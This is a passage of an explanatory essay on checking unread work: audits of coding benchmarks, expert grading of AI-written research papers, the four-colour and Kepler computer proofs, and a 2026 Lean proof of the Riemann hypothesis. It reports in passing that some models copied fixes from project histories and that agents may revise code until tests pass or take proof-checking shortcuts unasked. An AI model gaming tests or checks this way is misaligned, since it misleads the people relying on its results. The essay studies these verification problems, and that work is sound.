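A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, did find tests of this kind among the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. The best models' scores on that benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, while experienced engineers put the figure at 34.1%. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, which could let an incomplete solution pass. The agents and researcher found this problem in only 4.1%.

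*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable, mainly because their descriptions were ambiguous or their tests too strict. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew that advice after its own audit.

A model can also pass a fair test without solving the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning trace for one of them, the model recalled an option that the tests required but the task description didn't. It apparently knew about the option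 from the software's release notes.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

The people who maintain a project can apply standards that its tests don't cover. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 changes written by AI models released between 2024 and 2025. Most of the changes had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. After allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR concluded that they would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed.

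To measure that inconsistency, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, though the sample is small enough that the true figure could easily be more than ten points higher or lower. Maintainers' verdicts are therefore a noisy measure of quality, and some of the rejections were about style.

Others were about faults that matter to users. In some cases, the code passed the tests but didn't fix the reported problem, or it broke something else. METR warns that this doesn't show a fixed limit on what AI can do, since the models had one attempt and couldn't revise their work after criticism. The study also included no models from 2026.

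METR found much less evidence than OpenAI's audit that the tests were too strict. Maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and would have accepted a solution to only one of those problems. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution and concentrated on tasks that its model often failed, whereas METR asked whether particular rejected solutions were good enough to merge. The two can both be right, because a task can have an unfair test even if every solution submitted for it is bad.

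These maintainers knew their projects well, and the human-written changes in METR's sample averaged only about 17 lines. Other reviewers may do worse, since people with programming experience missed many bugs in experiments by McAleese and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues. If people read more of the code, they would probably catch some of the faults that tests miss, but they would not catch all of them.

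### Research papers without a test suite

Developers can usually write at least some tests for a program, but no test can settle whether an experiment answers an interesting question or whether its conclusion follows. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore used expert graders in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to agents using Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to specialised processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' written work.

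The agents did all the engineering without human help, except for one software fault that the researchers had to fix. They surveyed earlier work, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied a script to reproduce all their results. Both papers were still rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

One question was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the data it was built for. The agent tried six approaches in its first 14 hours, mostly on artificially altered data, and abandoned them all. It then argued that the model's internal workings held no useful signal. Six failed attempts don't show that no method can work, and Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called the argument "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He also found that the agent's paper contributed little beyond earlier research.

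The other paper was about the personas that language models can adopt. David Africa, one of the original authors, found the choice of experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had picked the personality traits it studied without a good reason and used a possibly circular measure. Rerunning its script would not reveal either fault, because every calculation could be right while the method was wrong, as with the discount missing from Sara's bill.

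Kirgis and colleagues write that grading a paper in this depth takes experts days, which is one reason they studied only two. The original authors could also draw on months of earlier work on the same questions.

A less informed reader would probably have noticed that something was wrong. Both papers were hard to follow and exceeded the conference's page limit, and one had no figures in its main text. AI reviewers that had no information about the original papers also raised many of the same objections as the experts. In 15 rounds of review, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance.

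Such a reader would have been less likely to see how serious the problems were. The AI reviewers mixed the most damaging objections with many minor ones. The agents' own reviewer usually gave a "weak reject", while an outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. A reader also has to know the earlier research to recognize that a result repeats it. Ordinary peer reviewers might not, because they often review papers outside their own field and have only a few hours. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

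The AI reviewers' rejections don't show that they can tell good papers from bad ones, since both papers were bad. The experts' verdicts are also limited evidence, because the experts knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers were also known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran into similar problems, but three papers are a very small sample. The study is better evidence of how hard such work is to judge than of how often agents will fail at it.

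### Relying on code that nobody has read

People have always relied on software they haven't read. No one has read all the code in a phone. Engineers trust that code because they have tested it, divided it into parts with separate purposes, and made particular people responsible for each part. Human review was never a complete safeguard. The Zig version of Bun, which Sumner began without AI, had many bugs. At the company studied by He and colleagues, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment before AI wrote much of the code.

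This reply works well for the Bun port, because there was an older program to compare with and a large set of existing tests, and most failures would be visible to somebody. But in ordinary software, whoever wrote each part has usually understood it, and may know where to look when something goes wrong. Sumner kept much of this advantage by having the agents follow the old code closely, so that engineers who knew the Zig version could understand the Rust one. If agents write a new program and nobody reads it, there may be nobody who understands it well enough to know where to look.

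Passing tests is also weaker evidence that code is correct when an agent keeps revising the code until it passes. This removes the faults that the tests can detect and may leave the rest. People sometimes do this too, but agents can do it thousands of times. If the agent also writes the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests. For example, an agent that overlooks Sara's discount may write a program that ignores it and then a test that expects $14.

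Extra AI reviewers don't necessarily solve this problem. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing. In the Bun port, the same model wrote and reviewed the code. Hiding the writer's reasoning from the reviewers may have made them more independent, but they would still share any gaps in the model's knowledge.

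Accountability depends on someone finding the mistakes. Sumner is accountable for the port, and users can report crashes in Bun for his team to fix. But a bad research paper may never cause a visible failure. If other researchers had believed the agent's claim that no useful signal existed, they might have stopped looking for one.

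## Computer proofs that no person could read: the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Long before AI agents wrote software, mathematicians had to decide what to do with proofs that nobody could read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. The proof relied on 1,200 hours of computer calculation.

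The four-colour problem dates from 1852. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof that stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Anyone with the right training could have read Kempe's paper in an afternoon, so a mistake can go unnoticed for years even in a proof that people can read.

### How the four-colour proof works

Kempe's proof contained a mistake, but mathematicians kept using his strategy. If some maps need five colours, one of them has the fewest countries, so every map with fewer countries needs at most four colours. The aim is to show that this smallest map can't exist. The proof only needs to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each corner.

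Some arrangements of countries can't appear in the smallest map that needs more than four colours. If that map had a country with three neighbours, we could merge the country with one of them and colour the resulting smaller map with four colours. When we put the country back, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it. Four colours are then enough for the whole map, which is a contradiction. Mathematicians call an arrangement "reducible" if an argument of this kind rules it out. Kempe showed that a country with two, three or four neighbours is reducible, but his argument for five neighbours was wrong.

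Later mathematicians looked for larger reducible arrangements. Wilson, in a history of the problem, describes one that George Birkhoff found in 1913, in which a ring of six countries surrounds four countries with five sides each. There are 31 essentially different ways to colour the ring. Sixteen of these leave colours for the four countries inside, and the other 15 can be made to do so by swapping pairs of colours in parts of the map. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings, which is why the proof needed a computer.

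The other half of the proof shows that every map contains at least one arrangement from a list, which makes the list "unavoidable". The proof gives each country with k sides a charge of 6 − k, so a pentagon has a charge of 1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. In a map with F countries, counting the surrounding sea as one, the average number of sides is 6 − 12/F, so the charges always add up to 12.

Wilson uses these charges to prove a 1904 result that a map whose countries all have at least five sides must contain two neighbouring pentagons or a pentagon next to a hexagon. The proof starts by assuming that the map contains neither, so all five neighbours of each pentagon have at least seven sides. Each pentagon then gives a fifth of a unit of charge to each neighbour.

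- Pentagons end with no charge, and hexagons still have none.
- A heptagon starts at −1 and would need charge from six pentagons to end above zero, but two of those six would be neighbours.
- An octagon starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, and larger countries end up even lower.

No country has a positive charge, yet the total is still 12. That is impossible, so the list is unavoidable.

Nobody has shown that those two arrangements are reducible, so this short argument doesn't prove the four-colour theorem. Appel and Haken's proof needed 487 rules for moving charge around and a list of 1,482 arrangements. They used a computer to show that each arrangement was reducible.

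### What readers could check

Appel and Haken estimated that a person could check the rules for moving charge in a couple of months, and the journal's referees checked them from complete notes. According to Wilson, checking the computer's work on the reductions by hand would take someone about five years of full-time work for just one of the more difficult arrangements. The referees checked the reductions with an independent computer program instead.

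The part of the proof that people could read had many mistakes. Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month checking its 700 pages and found about 800 mistakes, mostly typing errors. She corrected all but 50 herself, and the remaining 50 took five days to repair. Haken found this reassuring, because a faulty arrangement could usually be replaced by others without affecting the rest of the proof. Such an argument is sturdier than the chain of steps in the simple model of a careful reader, where one wrong step invalidates the whole argument. But a fault in the program that tested the arrangements could have affected hundreds of them at once.

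In the 1990s, four mathematicians found a shorter proof. It used 633 arrangements and, according to *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids and other combinatorial problems* (2020), only 32 rules for moving charge. It was easier to check but still depended on computers. *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 2014) explains that the mathematicians gave no proofs for two of its lemmas and instead reported verifying them by computer. They also supplied the programs.

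Georges Gonthier, in *Formal Proof* (2008), explains why this left him unsatisfied. Running the same program several times does little to show that it is right, because the most common cause of computer error is a programmer's mistake. In 2000 he set out to prove that part of the 1990s program did what it was supposed to do. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had stated its purpose correctly. He decided that the only way to settle this was to put the entire theorem, not just the program, into a form that a computer could check, which he finished doing in 2005.

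### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Gonthier used Coq, a proof assistant in which people write proofs as code. A small part of the software, called the kernel, checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Proof | erefl 4 |
| Kernel | calculates 2 + 2, gets 4 and accepts the proof |

Under the rule "erefl", everything equals itself, so "erefl 4" proves that 4 = 4. To check that this also proves 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel uses the definition of addition. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 2 is S(S(0)). Addition needs only two rules: 0 + m = m, and S(n) + m = S(n + m). Applying the second rule twice and the first rule once turns 2 + 2 into S(S(2)), which is 4. If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel would get 4 on one side and 5 on the other, and reject the proof.

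The same method works for calculations that no person could follow. Gonthier wrote a program to test whether an arrangement is reducible, and proved in Coq that its positive results are always correct. To show that an arrangement is reducible, Coq then only has to run the program and check that it returns "true". For the largest arrangements this covers about 20 million cases, but the proof for each arrangement takes only a few lines.

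A person who relies on such a proof has to trust the kernel, the definitions and the statement. If addition were defined so that it always added one too many, the kernel would accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 5. Even with the correct definition, it would accept a proof that Sara's fruit costs $14 if the statement left out a discount the shop had promised her. The kernel only checks whether the proof establishes the statement it is given, so a person has to decide whether that is the right statement.

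Gonthier ran into this problem. His first complete theorem was about "hypermaps", which describe maps using lists and permutations. A sceptic would have had to work through about 5,000 lines of difficult material to confirm that the theorem was about colouring maps. Gonthier therefore proved a second version that refers to regions of the ordinary plane. Its meaning depends on about 40 lines of basic topology and 100 lines describing the real numbers, so someone who trusts Coq can read those and skip the rest.

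### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed 12 referees, whereas most journals use one to three.

The proof first reduces the problem from infinitely many balls to one ball and its near neighbours. It represents each arrangement that might beat Kepler's as a network of points and lines. A computer lists all these networks, and other programs then rule them out one at a time. The referees therefore had to judge hundreds of pages of mathematics, three large bodies of computer code, and whether the code did what the mathematics required.

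The referees did much of their reviewing in a seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest, which lasted three years, according to *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. They checked many individual claims and found them essentially correct. In 2002 they reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify it. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) writes that they "became exhausted and quit". The full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete certification.

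Being 99% certain would be excellent in most fields, but mathematicians build on one another's results, so small doubts about many theorems add up just as small doubts about many steps do.

### Flyspeck

Hales had grown frustrated with the delay, and in January 2003 he announced a project to check the proof by computer. He called it Flyspeck, after the initials of "formal proof of Kepler". Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi finished it in 2014. The project took about 20 person-years of work and around half a million lines of proof code.

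Most of Flyspeck uses the proof assistant HOL Light. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, say that its kernel has only a few hundred lines, with ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms. Every proof has to go through this kernel, so the collaborators did not need to trust one another. Hales notes that any formal proof of a lemma advanced the project, no matter who produced it or how.

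The kernel also didn't need to trust the programs that searched for proofs. Part of the proof shows that certain sets of inequalities have no solution. Hales and colleagues give this small example:

x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 5.

Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first eliminates y. This leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is less than 4.83, which contradicts x ≥ 5. Finding suitable multipliers can take a long search when there are many inequalities, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, as with Cole's factors. Flyspeck used ordinary software to find the multipliers for 43,078 such problems, and HOL Light checked them all.

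Verifying several hundred harder inequalities took far longer, about 5,000 hours of processor time. A second run on different machines in the Netherlands gave identical results.

The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in a part of the original proof called the main estimate, and the referees had evidently missed it. The team also found a fault in one of the original programs. It had not affected the 1998 result, but it caused an early draft of the revised proof to overlook two networks. The referees were right to express confidence in the theorem without certifying every step of the proof. Flyspeck doesn't certify the 1998 proof either, because Hales and his colleagues rewrote the mathematics extensively before checking it.

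### What Flyspeck still asks people to trust

Even with a formal proof, somebody has to confirm that its final statement is Kepler's conjecture. The statement concerns balls of radius 1, whose centres must be at least 2 apart. It says that for every such packing there is a number c for which, whenever r is at least 1, the number of centres within a distance r of a fixed point is at most

πr³/√18 + cr².

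A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ shows that the balls fill at most a fraction π/√18 + c/r of the container, apart from small effects at its edge. As the container grows, c/r approaches zero, leaving π/√18, or about 0.74. A mathematician can check this, along with the definitions, in a few minutes without reading any of the half million lines.

The step that connects the two proof assistants needs more careful checking. The team made the list of networks in a second system, Isabelle, then translated the resulting statement by hand into HOL Light, which accepts it as an assumption. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project. HOL Light's kernel can't catch a mistake in the translation because it has no access to the Isabelle original.

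The kernel could also be faulty. Researchers have examined HOL Light's kernel closely, and a colleague of Hales replayed the main part of the proof in a separate system, HOL Zero. Hales and colleagues consider a false theorem extremely unlikely unless a user deliberately tampers with the system. They quote advice that an auditor "must assume malicious intent", because someone could exploit a flaw to finish a project on time. Kirchner and colleagues call this kind of requirement soundness.

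Formal proofs also take a lot of work to write. One measure of this is the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary proof. It is named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who built an early system for checking proofs by computer. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk found factors of about four in a few early examples, comparing compressed files so that long names and spacing would matter less. A cruder estimate for Flyspeck, based on line counts, gives a factor of around 30, taking the ordinary text and appendix as about 15,000 lines (nearly 400 pages at 40 lines a page). That figure is inflated, because some of the formal code replaces calculations that the ordinary text leaves to separate programs.

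### Proof or experiment

Gonthier and Hales answered practical doubts about these theorems. Philosophers had also asked whether people who rely on a computer know a theorem in the way mathematicians always had.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the four-colour theorem is partly empirical knowledge, unlike traditional mathematics, which people can know *a priori*, or without evidence from experience. He held that proofs are convincing, can be written formally and are surveyable, meaning that a person can read and check them as a whole. Nobody had surveyed the proof by Appel and Haken. To accept it, a mathematician had to believe that a computer running a particular program had produced certain results, and that the computer and the program were reliable. Tymoczko regarded these as claims about the physical world, supported by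 something like an experiment.

Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Simon, a brilliant mathematician on Mars. Simon first publishes ordinary proofs, then begins to announce that some proofs are too long to print but that he has checked them himself. His colleagues can confirm only some of these results, but they admire him so much that they accept them all, and "Simon says" becomes a recognised way of justifying a theorem. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, although there is better evidence that computers are reliable.

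Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check it. People want proofs to be surveyable so that they can find mistakes, but an argument too long to read may still be a good proof. On this view, Appel and Haken used a new way of checking and did not change the idea of proof. Teller is right that a valid argument stays valid however long it is. But Tymoczko can accept this and still ask how anyone knows that the long argument is valid. If the answer depends on a machine's reliability, the knowledge rests partly on experience.

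Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted this, but denied that it was new. In *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), they pointed out that anyone who relies on a calculation assumes that the method is sound, that the instructions carry it out properly, that the person or machine followed them, and that the reported result is the one obtained. People make the same assumptions about calculations done with a pencil. Cole's audience had to trust their own eyes and arithmetic when they checked his multiplication. Kempe's proof also supports this reply, since confidence in it rested for 11 years on readers who had missed the mistake.

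The main objection is that this makes nearly all mathematics empirical. A person needs eyesight and memory to work through a proof, but facts about eyesight and memory aren't necessarily part of the reason for believing the theorem. Tyler Burge developed this distinction and applied it to machines in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998).

Burge argues that people are entitled to believe testimony they understand unless they have reason not to. They don't first have to collect evidence that the speaker is honest and competent. Hearing the words makes the knowledge possible but isn't part of its justification. A computer's output can also come from reasoning, either the machine's own or its designers'. Someone who accepts a theorem from a computer could therefore know it a priori, much as a student might know a theorem from a teacher.

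This entitlement lapses when there is reason for doubt, and there often is with computers. The referees of the four-colour proof did not rely on the first program alone, and Gonthier wasn't satisfied even with a second. Once a person needs evidence that a source is reliable, the justification becomes empirical again. The objection is stronger for language models, which can state false claims as fluently as true ones. Burge's argument may explain what kind of knowledge a trustworthy machine could provide, but it does little to help people decide which machines to trust.

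### Opacity and a record of success

Paul Humphreys, who wrote mainly about computer simulations in science, described the same difficulty without asking whether the knowledge was a priori. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), he called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know everything about it that matters for justifying its result. A process is essentially opaque if the person, by nature, could never know all of this. The reductions in the four-colour proof are a good example of opacity because nobody could follow all the steps, even though any one of them is easy to understand.

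Whether Flyspeck is opaque depends on what a person needs to know about it. If they need to know every step of the calculation, it is opaque. If the statement, the definitions and a kernel of a few hundred lines are enough, a patient person could know most of what matters. People are also opaque to themselves by the first standard, because nobody knows everything that happens in their brain when they recognise a valid argument, so opacity alone can't be a reason to reject a result.

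Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can be justified in trusting an opaque process if it is reliable, meaning it gives correct results most of the time. Their evidence that a simulation is reliable included software tests, agreement between different models, expert judgement and a history of successful use. Engineers already rely on code they haven't read for similar reasons.

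The usual objection is that a good record on old problems may not carry over to new ones. A program that has solved a thousand easy problems could fail on the first hard one, and if nobody can check that answer independently, the failure won't enter the record. Being correct most of the time is also a low standard for a proof, because one false lemma may ruin the result.

This objection applies less to a kernel than to most software, because the same few hundred lines check both easy and hard proofs. But most people who use a proof assistant are trying to prove true statements, so a long record of accepting their proofs is good evidence that the kernel accepts valid proofs (completeness) but weak evidence that it rejects invalid ones (soundness). Better evidence of soundness is that experts have searched the kernel for faults, researchers have formally verified much of its logic, and other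 systems have rechecked its proofs.

None of these replies provides what Tymoczko thought was missing, a person who had followed the whole argument. A reader who accepts the four-colour theorem because Coq has checked the proof may have no idea why four colours are enough. Gonthier reports that formalising the proof led him to new mathematics and a better understanding of its structure, but that benefit went mainly to him.

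Mathematicians now have better grounds for believing that both theorems are correct than for believing many that appear in ordinary journals, although nobody has read either proof in full. According to Hales and colleagues, only a small part of an audit needs a specialist in the mathematics, and any trained user of the proof assistants can do the rest. The specialist has to decide whether the definitions and the final statement mean what they should. A proof assistant's kernel cannot check this, whether the proof has half a million lines or 17 million, like the one put forward for the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

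## The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, and returns another. It returns zero for every negative even number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other number for which it returns zero has a real part of 1/2.

These other zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from the standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. If Riemann was right, the error in the estimated number of primes up to x never grows much faster than √x. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the mathematicians Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed in 2021 that trillions of zeros obey the rule, but no number of examples could rule out a later exception.

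On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, in 175,187 files, but no paper that other mathematicians could read. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. Nobody had read all of it, and Alpöge did not fully understand it.

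### How the proof appeared

The main work took about six weeks. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese report on the release, it began on 6 October, and Alpöge made the crucial advance on 15 November by combining several methods. The next day he and Claude had a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. Those functions describe, for instance, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

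The argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov needed to limit the number of solutions to an equation, so he built a polynomial that was zero many times over at each solution. For example, (x − 1)³ is zero three times over at x = 1, meaning that its first two derivatives are also zero there. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

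Stepanov's method doesn't carry over directly to whole numbers because they have no derivatives. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes extracts from a note in which Alpöge describes a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using a chain of length √X to count primes up to X. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right situation, and that Claude then "began to leave me in awe".

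The note was the only part of the release that a person could read, and it was the part Alpöge trusted least. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he said that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. His description of them came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". He expected the Lean code to settle any doubt.

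Alpöge had also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many news reports repeated the figure. On 23 November he said the written version was a joke and apologised, according to Techno-Science (2026). The Lean code was real, and anyone could download it. In December, The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still gave the solution's length as "17 million lines of code, or 250,000 pages".

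### What each check rules out

Lean can accept a file that doesn't prove the theorem in its title. Someone who wanted a bogus proof to pass could leave a gap, assume the conclusion, or give the name "Riemann hypothesis" to an easy statement such as 2 + 2 = 4. They could also hide a program in the file that interferes with the checking, or exploit a bug in Lean's kernel. Any of this could happen without Alpöge intending it, since AI agents sometimes take such shortcuts unasked, as they did in the Bun port.

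Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files without errors. This showed that the release was complete and that Lean could process all of it. But files that compile can still contain gaps, because Lean accepts "sorry" in place of a proof and gives only a warning. Lean files can also contain programs that run during compilation, so compiling without errors doesn't rule out tampering either.

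To guard against tampering, the people checking the proof also used an export that contains the definitions, statements and proofs as plain data. Nothing in the file can run, so a program hidden in the original code could not affect the result.

Several independent programs then rechecked the steps. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the joint statement of 21 November, in which the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative mention Lean's official kernel, the checkers con-leche and con-ron, and other tools in different programming languages. In Sutherland's runs, con-leche took just over three minutes and another checker, nanoda, took about 28. The checker lean4lean at first failed on five files because they reached its computation limit, but it accepted them after he raised it.

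Proof checkers that different people wrote in different languages are unlikely to all contain the same bug. Using several of them is especially valuable when an AI system has produced the proof, because a system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it could stumble on a bug that no mathematician has met in ordinary use.

Sutherland next looked at the axioms, the statements that a proof may use without proving them. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, and the list shows whether a gap marked "sorry" remains anywhere in the argument. Sutherland found only the three axioms that Lean users ordinarily accept. One is the axiom of choice, which is standard in mathematics. Another treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, and the third concerns grouping equivalent objects. The proof therefore had no unfinished steps and did not assume the hypothesis.

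A list of axioms is also useful when it contains extra ones. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to the zeta functions of some other number systems. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report, describes an independent check the next day, which found that the new code compiled and relied on three outside axioms that Axiom had declared. Each is supposed to state a theorem from the literature. Somebody still has to compare them with the original theorems, but the list shows which statements to check.

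All these checks could succeed for a theorem that was not the Riemann hypothesis. People therefore had to examine the statement, and here they had an unusual advantage, because Mathlib already contained one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they and others put it there, and they published their account 16 months before Alpöge's announcement. Neither he nor Claude could have written it to suit the proof. In words, it says:

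For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not a negative even number, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The condition about 1 is needed because every function in Lean must return a value for every input. The zeta function is undefined at 1, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary value there, and the statement excludes that point.

A sceptic could still ask whether Mathlib's ζ is the zeta function. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem, only one function has both properties. A reader who knows that theorem can confirm that the definition is right without studying how Mathlib constructs the function.

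IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matches Mathlib's statement. Sutherland used con-leche to compare five statements, including some about the generalised hypothesis. He also tested whether the result could be used to prove a statement known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and others have since derived some of its consequences for the primes. Such tests would probably fail if a definition were badly wrong.

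### What people still have to trust

According to Understanding AI, the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. That is nearly right, but a contradiction in Lean's logic, which the programs share, would also affect all of them. Nobody has found such a contradiction, and the logic's rules are close to those mathematicians have used for about a century.

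The Lean organisations say that formal proofs show the checkers con-leche and con-ron can't accept an incorrect proof. Such proofs are much stronger evidence of soundness than a long record of ordinary use, but they also rest on assumptions. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The proofs about the checkers must therefore either assume more than Lean's logic does or show only that the checkers follow its rules. A person also has to trust the hardware and the software that turned each checker into a runnable program.

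None of this requires much trust in Anthropic, because the code is public. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. Anthropic had a great deal to gain from a famous result, since it had made its stock market debut the day before the announcement, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. The Lean organisations might also like the publicity. If the evidence had been an unpublished reasoning trace or a private benchmark score, outsiders would have had to take the company's word for it.

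The referees of the Kepler conjecture proof took years to become 99% certain of it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, was "98 or 99 percent certain" of this proof on the day Alpöge released it, according to a New York Times article reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. He had not read the proof, and the joint statement had not yet appeared. He mainly doubted whether the code proved "the thing that you want it to be proving", a question the comparison with Mathlib resolved a day later.

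### Making the proof shorter

At ten seconds a line, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to read Alpöge's code once. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published two shorter versions. One, which they wrote to be readable, has about 300,000 lines. The other has about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines, and would take about five working weeks to read at the same speed.

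Both versions prove the same main statements as the original. More than 99% of the first proof was therefore unnecessary, and its length was a poor measure of how complicated the argument was. Alpöge had already acknowledged that the code contained many superfluous passages, which one might expect from a system that tries many approaches and has no reason to remove unneeded code afterwards.

Shortening a proof in Lean is much safer than shortening one in English. If Claude had left out a necessary step, as Kim and Lee's translator did in its printed example, the kernel would have rejected the result. A system can therefore cut and rearrange a formal proof thousands of times without anyone having to read each draft. Rubinstein finished checking the 76,000-line version on 26 November, and several tools accepted it.

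But 76,000 lines of compact Lean code are still not an explanation. Rubinstein has been writing one with the help of Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. His outline presents the main argument in 15 steps and connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by very large numbers, and then show that the objects can't be very large themselves. With whole numbers, for example, a non-negative number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 has to be zero. The proof gets the exponent 1/2 from this conflict between divisibility and size.

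| Version | Length | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code | 17.4 million lines | Several checkers accept it |
| Sernau's readable Lean code | about 300,000 lines | Independent checks passed |
| Sernau's compact Lean code | about 76,000 lines | Several checkers accept it |
| Rubinstein's exposition, 22 November | 265 pages | Incomplete, with some intermediate results unproved |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project's exposition | 1,687 pages | No full independent human review by 1 December |
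| Bartosz Naskręcki's exposition | 1,155 pages | No full independent human review by 1 December |

AI systems did much of the work on the two longest expositions. Both are far closer than the formal proof to something a specialist could read, but the Lean kernel has not checked the English. An exposition of a true theorem can still contain a wrong argument or a miracle step, and readers may be less alert to these because they know the theorem is true. If a step looks doubtful, a reader can look for the corresponding part of the Lean code and see exactly what it proves.

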